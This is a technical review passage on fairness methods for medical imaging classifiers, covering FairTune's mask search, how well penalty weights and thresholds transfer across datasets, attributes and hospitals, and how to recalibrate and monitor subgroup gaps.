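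| Only normalisation layers trainable | 81.2 | 76.6 | 6.4 |
| FairTune | 85.7 | 83.1 | 3.6 |

FairTune had the highest worst-group AUC in all 14 combinations. Freezing most of the network by a fixed rule raised worst-group AUC by about a point at most, so most of FairTune's gain came from searching for which parts to freeze. The AUC gap between groups did not always narrow. On the Papila eye photographs, the gap between men and women grew from 0.2 points to 3.6, although AUC for the worse-served sex rose from 88.8% to 90.2%.

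The developers also checked whether the goal of the search matters. On five of the datasets, searching for the best overall AUC gave a worst-group AUC of 80.4%, and searching for the best worst-group AUC gave 82.2%. The second search also gave a higher overall AUC on the test images, 84.7% against 83.5%. This is unexpected, because the first search should give the higher overall AUC if the validation sets are a good guide to test performance. Either aiming at the worst-served subgroup makes a network generalise better, or the validation sets were too small to pick the best mask reliably.

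The second explanation is plausible for the small datasets. Zong and colleagues put a tenth of Papila's 420 images in the validation set when they prepared it for MEDFAIR. Of those 42 or so images, perhaps nine show glaucoma, and only three or four of those nine come from men. FairTune's reported gains were measured on test images, so the search could not inflate them directly, but a search guided by so few cases can choose a mask almost at random.

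The mask search that optimised worst-group AUC consistently froze the first normalisation layer and the connected layers of the last four blocks. It chose to train some other components in about half of the cases. FairTune takes this as a sign that each dataset and attribute needs its own mask. The split could also mean that these components make no difference to the result, since the search would then choose to train them about half the time.

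Searching the validation set in this way is safer than computing a penalty on it, as Cherepanova and colleagues did, because the validation images influence only 36 yes-or-no choices and one learning rate instead of every parameter of the network. But on a collection of 16,000 skin photographs, the full search took 48 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14 hours to tune the learning rate of the network with all layers trainable and about one hour for a single training run.

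## Whether settings carry over to other datasets, attributes and hospitals

FairTune repeats its full search for every dataset and attribute. A hospital could skip that search if it could copy a penalty weight or trigger threshold from a published paper, and several papers report these values. The table lists the settings for three methods. Zubair and colleagues tuned MultiFair, which switches on its fairness loss when the AUC gap reaches τ. Kurian and colleagues tuned the worst-group margin. Shoby and colleagues fixed one weight in advance for neuron incidence redistribution, their penalty on dominant neurons.

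| Method | Images | Sensitive attribute | τ | Strength δ | δ/τ | Penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFair | FairVision eye scans | Sex | 0.04 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| MultiFair | FairVision eye scans | Race | 0.02 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.6 |
| MultiFair | Eye images with clinical notes | Sex or race | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| MultiFair | CheXpert chest X-rays | Sex | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.3 |
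| Worst-group margin | Retinal maps | Age, race and sex together | | | | 0.5 for each term |
| Worst-group margin | MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | Age, race and sex together | | | | 0.6 for each term |
| Neuron incidence redistribution | Skin lesions | None used in training | | | | 0.1 |
| Neuron incidence redistribution | Retinal maps | None used in training | | | | 0.1 |

The first two rows use the same images and network design, but the ratio δ/τ, which sets the strength of MultiFair's group factor, is 10 for sex and 30 for race. A subgroup whose AUC is 0.02 below the average therefore gets a factor of 1.2 in the model for sex and 1.6 in the model for race.

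Copying the race settings to another attribute could make the formula produce a negative factor. In Tan and colleagues' tests, ordinary training on skin lesions left an AUC gap of about 13 points between age groups. If two age groups lie 0.065 on either side of the average, a ratio of 30 gives the better-served group a factor of 1 − 30 × 0.065 = −0.95, which the software would have to clip at zero.

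The race settings may not be the best even for FairVision. Zubair and colleagues recommend changing one setting at a time while keeping the others in the middle of their ranges, which run from 0 to 0.08 for τ and from 0.2 to 0.8 for δ. Such a search would include a τ of 0.02 with a δ of 0.5 (a ratio of 25) and a τ of 0.04 with a δ of 0.6 (a ratio of 15), but never a τ of 0.02 with a δ of 0.6.

Similar values in the λ column can have different effects, because λ multiplies a different quantity in each method. When the gap between the sexes is 3.7 points, MultiFair's fairness loss is about 0.018, so a weight of 0.5 adds 0.009 to the total loss. In the earlier batch of eight images, the margin term for missed disease was 0.59, so the same weight adds 0.30.

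### Why a copied weight acts differently

Even two versions of one method can need very different weights, as FairCLIP's published code and Bakker and colleagues' corrected version did. The choice of settings also depends on the selection rule. Zubair and colleagues picked the settings with the highest equity-scaled AUC, while Kurian and colleagues balanced the joint equalized-odds gap against AUC. A developer using a different measure would probably have picked other settings from the same runs.

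Even with the same formula and rule, the patients make a difference. Suppose a batch of 64 images contains 32 diseased ones, and the loss uses the soft equalized-odds term with λ at 1. Subgroup A's diseased images have a higher mean score than subgroup B's, and the healthy images have the same mean in both subgroups. The term equals a quarter of the difference between the two diseased means, however many images each subgroup has. Its derivative with respect to the score is $1/(4n_A)$ for each diseased image in A and $-1/(4n_B)$ for each one in B, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of diseased images in A and B.

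The total push on B's diseased images is therefore always one quarter, and fewer images share it if B shrinks. Cross-entropy instead gives each image a push of $1/(64p)$ at score $p$, regardless of its subgroup. The table compares a hospital where B makes up half of the patients with one where B makes up one sixteenth.

| | B is one half | B is one sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased images from A and B | 16 and 16 | 30 and 2 |
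| Fairness push on each diseased image from B | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Cross-entropy push on one that scores 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| λ above which training lowers an image from A that scores 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.34 |
| Chance that the batch reverses the gap | 13% | 29% |

With the same λ, the fairness term pushes B's images half as hard as cross-entropy does at the first hospital and four times as hard at the second. The last row assumes that A's true mean is 0.10 higher than B's and that scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. If B's mean is higher than A's in a batch, the term lowers B's scores instead of raising them, and at the second hospital this push is strong enough to outweigh cross-entropy.

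Batch size changes the effect too. If subgroup B makes up one sixteenth of patients and half of all patients are diseased, 60% of random batches of 16 contain no diseased image from B, so in those batches the penalty term cannot act on B's missed cases. This happens in 13% of batches of 64 and almost no batches of 256. A rarer disease has a similar effect to a smaller subgroup, because it also leaves fewer diseased images to share the penalty's gradient.

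Zubair and colleagues tested sensitivity to subgroup size by rebuilding both eye datasets so that every subgroup had the same number of patients, either by repeating patients from small subgroups (upsampling) or by drawing fewer from large ones (downsampling). The table gives the AUC gap by race, in points.

| | Original mix | Upsampled | Downsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairVision | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
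| Eye images with clinical notes | 3.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

They conclude that the method stays stable. The overall AUC changed by less than a point, but the race gap almost doubled on the second dataset. Part of the change may be chance, since the original test set has only 158 Asian patients and the results for the balanced versions were averaged over three runs instead of six.

### The same images in different networks

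*FairTune* and MEDFAIR compared methods on one network design at a time, but results also vary with the choice of pretrained model. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) fine-tuned several pretrained models on the same chest X-rays and measured the gap in F1 score. MedCLIP with a transformer encoder had a gap of 12.6 points between the sexes and 7.1 between age groups, while GLoRIA had gaps of 2.5 and 0.4. A penalty set to switch on when the F1 gap exceeds 4 points would stay on for MedCLIP and might never switch on for GLoRIA.

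*FairMedFM* is broader, covering 17 datasets and 20 pretrained models, 11 for classification and 9 for outlining structures. On each dataset, most models performed better for the same sex. AUC was higher for women on MIMIC-CXR and on a Brazilian collection of eye photographs, and higher for men on two glaucoma datasets. An adjustment that favours women, such as a larger weight in the loss, might therefore narrow the gap on the glaucoma images but widen it on the X-rays.

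The benchmark also covers three fairness methods under two ways of adapting a model. Linear probing freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new final layer. LoRA also trains small additions inside the network. The results below are AUCs in percent, averaged over chest X-rays, skin lesions and eye images. LAFTR is the adversarial method also tested in MEDFAIR.

| | Women, linear probing | Men, linear probing | Women, LoRA | Men, LoRA |
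|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 75.5 | 76.0 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| Equal numbers per subgroup | 76.0 | 75.5 | 84.3 | 82.5 |
| GroupDRO | 75.2 | 75.7 | 80.0 | 78.7 |
| LAFTR | 76.2 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 80.7 |

GroupDRO barely changed the frozen models, but under LoRA it lowered AUC by about three points for both sexes. Resampling raised AUC for both sexes under LoRA. The AUC gap that the benchmark reports for each row equals the difference between the averaged AUCs for women and men. The models do better for women on the chest X-rays and for men on the eye images, so averaging across datasets lets opposite gaps cancel, and a gap of 0.5 points is weak evidence about the gap in any one dataset.

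### Several attributes at once

Zubair and colleagues train a separate MultiFair model for each attribute and leave a single model for several attributes to future work. A hospital concerned about both sex and race would therefore have two glaucoma models that could disagree about the same patient, and neither would control both the sex gap and the race gap.

Narrowing the gap for one attribute can also widen it for another. In this example, each column holds 100 diseased patients, and the fairness method improves detection only among older women.

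| Cases found | Young women | Older women | Young men | Older men | Sex gap, points | Age gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 75 | 75 | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| After | 70 | 85 | 75 | 80 | 0 | 10 |

No patient is worse off, and the sex gap has closed. But the age gap has doubled, and young women, who started with the lowest rate, have not benefited. A developer who measured only the sex gap would miss both problems.

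*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses a "debiasing paradox" of this kind, in which correcting for one characteristic reduces the representation of people already disadvantaged by another, overlooked characteristic. In its example, part of the pay gap between men and women comes from a pay penalty on mothers, so correcting for gender alone may disadvantage men who care for children.

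How often reducing bias on one attribute worsens it on another depends on the method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) applied fairness methods for ordinary software, not medical images, to one attribute and measured the bias on another. Five methods worsened bias on the second attribute by no more than 5%, but Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, which add synthetic records, had much larger side effects. In Kurian and colleagues' tests on retinal maps, FairBatch cut the ratio form of the equalized-odds gap for race from 0.398 to 0.320, while the gap for age rose from 0.402 to 0.418, an increase within the standard error of about 0.02.

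The worst-group margin, which pools the subgroups of all three attributes, narrowed every gap that Kurian and colleagues measured:

| Gap, ratio form | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal maps, ordinary training | 0.402 | 0.398 | 0.261 |
| Retinal maps, worst-group margin | 0.269 | 0.249 | 0.161 |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary training | 0.335 | 0.316 | 0.112 |
| Chest X-rays, worst-group margin | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.054 |

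This is the best evidence so far that one setting can work for several attributes. The two datasets needed similar weights, 0.5 and 0.6, although the networks and diseases differed. The similarity may be partly due to the batch size, which was 64 for both, because the strength of the margin depends on the number of images it sums over. Each term also selects only one subgroup per batch. If the youngest patients score lowest in nearly every batch, the term for missed disease seldom acts directly on women or Black patients.

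The pool contains subgroups defined by a single attribute, such as women or patients over 60, but no intersections, such as Black women over 60. Kurian and colleagues expect the margin to help patients in these intersections anyway, because low-scoring images often belong to several of the weaker subgroups, but they measured gaps for only one attribute at a time. Training on intersections would leave too few images of each in a batch. Two age bands, three racial groups and two sexes make 12 combinations, and a batch of 64 retinal maps holds about 33 diseased ones, an average of fewer than three per combination.

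Differences between intersecting groups are just as hard to test. Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within each hospital, then within narrower strata. Within a single hospital, the race gap in AUC typically had to exceed 0.066 to count as significant. That minimum rose to 0.099 when they also held the X-ray view fixed, and to 0.143 when they added age bands. In the narrowest strata, only about a quarter of their resamples had both diseased and healthy images in every group. An AUC gap of 0.10 in a small intersection could therefore go undetected even in collections of tens of thousands of X-rays.

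### Neuron incidence redistribution

A fairness term that uses no patient attributes avoids having to choose between them. Shoby and colleagues based theirs on an observation about skin-lesion classifiers. The ten neurons in the network's last hidden layer that responded most strongly to lesions in young women responded even more strongly to lesions in older men. They also tended to respond more strongly to older and male patients in general, whether or not the patients had the disease. These neurons thus respond to signs of age and sex as well as to disease, which could raise the scores of older men and lower those of young women.

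Their penalty spreads the evidence for disease over more neurons. For each neuron $j$, the method computes an incidence, the average activation $z_{ij}$ over the images in the batch, weighted by each image's score $p_i$:

$$\phi_j=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,z_{ij}}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The penalty is the variance of these incidences across the layer's neurons. For example, suppose a layer has three neurons and there are two images. The first image scores 0.9 and has activations of 4, 1 and 1, and the second scores 0.1 and has activations of 0, 1 and 1. The incidences are 3.6, 1 and 1, and their variance is 1.50. If the first image had activations of 2, 2 and 2 instead, the incidences would be 1.8, 1.9 and 1.9, and the variance would drop to 0.002.

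Shoby and colleagues used the same λ (0.1), network (ResNet-18) and learning rate on two datasets to see whether the method works without tuning for each.

| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions: AUC | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| TPR gap, age | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| FPR gap, age | 12.8 | 12.3 |
| TPR gap, sex | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| FPR gap, sex | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Retinal maps: AUC | 84.7 | 81.7 |
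| TPR gap, age | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| FPR gap, age | 12.7 | 1.8 |
| TPR gap, sex | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| FPR gap, sex | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| TPR gap, race | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| FPR gap, race | 15.7 | 10.7 |

Nine of the ten gaps narrowed, but the weight had different effects on the two image types. The TPR gaps almost disappeared on the skin lesions but hardly changed on the retinal maps, where AUC also fell and one FPR gap doubled.

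Shoby and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small dataset and to imbalance between the groups. The dataset's size is a plausible cause, since it has 3,300 maps against about 10,000 skin images, but imbalance is not, because the racial groups are equal in size and so are the two age groups. The doubled FPR gap between the sexes could easily be due to chance in a test set of about 660 maps. The skin results may also be inflated, because Shoby and colleagues split those data by image, so photographs of one lesion can appear in both the training and the test set.

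A fixed λ is unreliable because the penalty depends on the scale of the activations. If a network halves every activation in the last hidden layer and doubles the weights that follow, its predictions stay the same, but the penalty falls to a quarter because it is a variance. A λ of 0.1 is thus four times as strong in a network whose activations are twice as large. Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking the activations, without spreading the evidence. Dividing the variance by the squared mean incidence would remove both problems.

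### Parity at another hospital

Classifiers often lose accuracy on data from hospitals that supplied none of their training data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of specificity on data from outside sites, although sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which only 27 tested on a centre that had supplied no training data. Accuracy in those tests fell by a median of 0.064.

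A general loss does not by itself widen a gap. If a move changes an error rate by $\Delta_A$ in subgroup A and by $\Delta_B$ in subgroup B, the signed gap between them becomes

$$G_{\text{new}}=G_{\text{old}}+(\Delta_A-\Delta_B).$$

The gap between two groups changes on a new dataset only if their error rates change by different amounts. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared these changes for a network trained on CheXpert X-rays to recognise images without any finding. A false positive here means that the network classifies an ill patient as healthy. From CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the gap between them (women's rate minus men's) went from −0.1 to 3.2 points.

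That study was the largest test of the question before 2025. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They then tested the networks on a mix of five other chest X-ray collections. The fairness methods worked well at the training hospital. For ordinary networks trained to detect an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and GroupDRO and adversarial training could close this gap with a similar AUC.

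Networks with a high AUC on data from the source they were trained on (internal data) also tended to have a high AUC on data from other sources (external data). The fairness gap was much less predictable. Across the 16 combinations of label and attribute, the correlation between the internal and external gaps was negative in five and weakly positive in three. For fluid around the lungs by age, the correlation was 0.98, so the networks that were fairest on internal data were also fairest on external data. For a collapsed lung by sex and race, it was −0.50, so a developer who picked the network with the smallest internal gap would tend to get a larger external one.

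Yang and colleagues also looked for a better selection rule that uses only the home data, comparing eight rules over 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute. Choosing networks whose internal features revealed least about the sensitive attribute led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing those with the smallest home gap. Among the training methods, adversarial training, which hides the attribute, did best. The reported p-values, which go down to $10^{-117}$, overstate the strength of the evidence. They come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the 42 results for each rule, and a test of this sort gives tiny p-values for almost any difference.

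In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) dispute that hiding the attribute is the right goal. They distinguish two targets. Marginal invariance requires the network's features to have the same distribution in every subgroup, which implies demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among patients with the same diagnosis, which implies equalized odds. If prevalence differs between two subgroups, marginal invariance forces their error rates to add up to at least that difference. For example, if 10% of one subgroup and 30% of the other are ill, the error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points.

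They found that most common methods do not remove the information, and they tested both targets with one that does. The table shows AUC and the equalized-odds gap on three sets of records.

| | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census: AUC | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| US census: gap | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census: AUC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
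| Dutch census: gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| US crime statistics: AUC | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| US crime statistics: gap | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Marginal invariance widened the gap every time, while class-conditional invariance closed it in the census data but not in the crime statistics. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods left much of the attribute information in place. If so, Yang and colleagues' rule can still be sensible for choosing among ordinary networks, even though removing all information about the attribute would do harm where prevalence differs.

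Demographic parity and equalized odds also behave differently when a classifier moves to another hospital. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in both subgroups, and 20% of each subgroup are ill. It flags 24% of each, so it meets both targets. If prevalence in one subgroup is 10% at the next hospital, the same classifier flags 17% of that subgroup, which breaks demographic parity but not equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues prove this in general for shifts in prevalence alone. They assume that images of diseased patients look the same at both hospitals, as do images of healthy patients. A new scanner or sicker patients would violate that assumption.

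Newer data suggest that hospitals differ in more than prevalence. Lotfinia and colleagues applied the same models with the same thresholds to five chest X-ray collections and compared the results between the sexes.

| Collection | Models with a significant FPR gap between the sexes |
|---|---|
| PadChest | 46 of 54 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 93 of 117 |
| CheXpert | 55 of 117 |
| VinDr-CXR | 36 of 90 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 0 of 54 |

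A developer who tested only on the NIH images would have concluded that the models treat men and women alike. The NIH test set has fewer patients than most of the others, so testing on it may have missed some real gaps.

A fix can also be unnecessary at a new site. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) studied networks that outline the heart on MRI scans. Showing the network more scans from the smaller ethnic group narrowed the performance gap on the original data but not on an outside dataset, where ordinary training produced no significant gap. Cropping the scans to the heart worked better, and it raised performance for both groups on the outside data. Earlier work had traced the difference between ethnic groups mainly to parts of the image outside the heart. Removing a known cause of a gap therefore seems safer than reusing a weight from another dataset.

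In *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs* (MICCAI 2025), Luo, Zhou and colleagues added a loss that rewarded the network for attending to the regions of chest X-rays that radiologists had marked as important for a diagnosis. They trained on four collections and tested on two others for lung nodules, edema and fluid around the lungs, and measured fairness gaps by sex and age.

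The paper reports improvement in 27 of 30 comparisons, but its table shows that 18 of 24 gaps narrowed. The table also lists six scores for how well the network's attention matched the radiologists', which are not fairness measures. The gap in sensitivity narrowed in all six combinations of disease and attribute. For fluid around the lungs, for example, the gap by age fell from 17.4 to 11.3 points. For nodules, where the test set has only 247 images, the age gap in AUC widened from 10.5 to 11.4 points.

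The setting here is the share of training images with human guidance. Fairness gaps shrank as this share rose to 75% and grew again at 100%. Replacing the radiologists' marks with random regions also narrowed the gaps but lowered accuracy. Zietlow and colleagues found a similar pattern when fairness methods damaged a network. The radiologists' marks improved accuracy on the outside images, so damage cannot fully explain the narrower gaps.

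### What a developer can reuse

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* points out that opposing explanations of a gap between groups can fit the same training data equally well, and that each calls for a different remedy. Data from one hospital are therefore not enough to determine whether its settings will suit another. The second hospital needs some local data, and the remaining question is how much tuning it can avoid.

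Normalising the loss terms removes the differences in scale. The developer picks a ratio $r$ and computes the weight from the sizes of the two gradients:

$$\lambda=r\,\frac{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{task}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{fair}}\rVert}.$$

An $r$ of 0.1 then means that the fairness term's gradient is one tenth the size of the task loss's, whether the raw term is a variance or a distance in the thousands. This would bring FairCLIP's two weights much closer together. Normalising helps less with a small subgroup. In the worked case, the fairness gradient on the scores roughly doubles when B shrinks to one sixteenth, so normalising halves λ, but the push on each of B's images has grown eightfold and is still four times too strong. If the ratio is recomputed at every step, a fairness gradient close to zero would also produce an enormous λ, so it is safer to measure the ratio early in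 training and then keep it fixed.

Limits in clinical units carry over better than penalty weights do, but their consequences still depend on prevalence. A TPR gap of 0.05 means one extra missed case for every 2,000 people screened where 1% are ill, and one for every 100 where 20% are. A limit on extra missed cases per 1,000 people would take prevalence into account. Few developers state any limit. Reporting guidelines now recommend giving performance by subgroup, as Lotfinia and colleagues note, but of the 78 fetal ultrasound studies, only 11 did so and none had set a fairness threshold beforehand.

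Recalibration at each site adjusts the scores or the decision threshold and leaves the network alone. If only the prevalence has changed, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a formula is enough:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If a model was trained where 20% of patients are ill, a score of 0.50 has to be corrected to 0.17 where 5% are ill. When prevalence changes differently in each subgroup, each subgroup needs its own correction. These corrections make the scores accurate as probabilities but can bring back a gap in error rates. Yang and colleagues found that smaller gaps in error rates went with larger gaps in calibration in their own networks.

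If the images have changed too, the hospital needs its own labelled patients. Setting a threshold that catches 80% of cases, to within five percentage points, takes about 246 diseased patients, or roughly 4,900 people screened at a prevalence of 5%. Doing the same for a subgroup that makes up 8.5% of patients, as Asian patients do in FairVision, would mean screening almost 58,000. Gao and colleagues' subgroup thresholds failed at a second hospital, which shows the risk of skipping this step. For most small subgroups, there is only enough data for one local threshold shared by all patients, perhaps with a separate one for each X-ray view.

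Small subgroups also slow monitoring after installation. A hospital that diagnoses ten patients a month from its smallest subgroup needs ten months to collect 100, and even then the TPR gap has a margin of error of about ±0.11. The count also tends to miss the most important errors, sick patients whom the model labels healthy, because these patients often get no second test. A hospital can track the share of images the model flags in each subgroup every week, because this requires no diagnoses. A sudden change in that share after a new scanner or a software update is a good reason to have radiologists reread a sample of the images the model labeled healthy.
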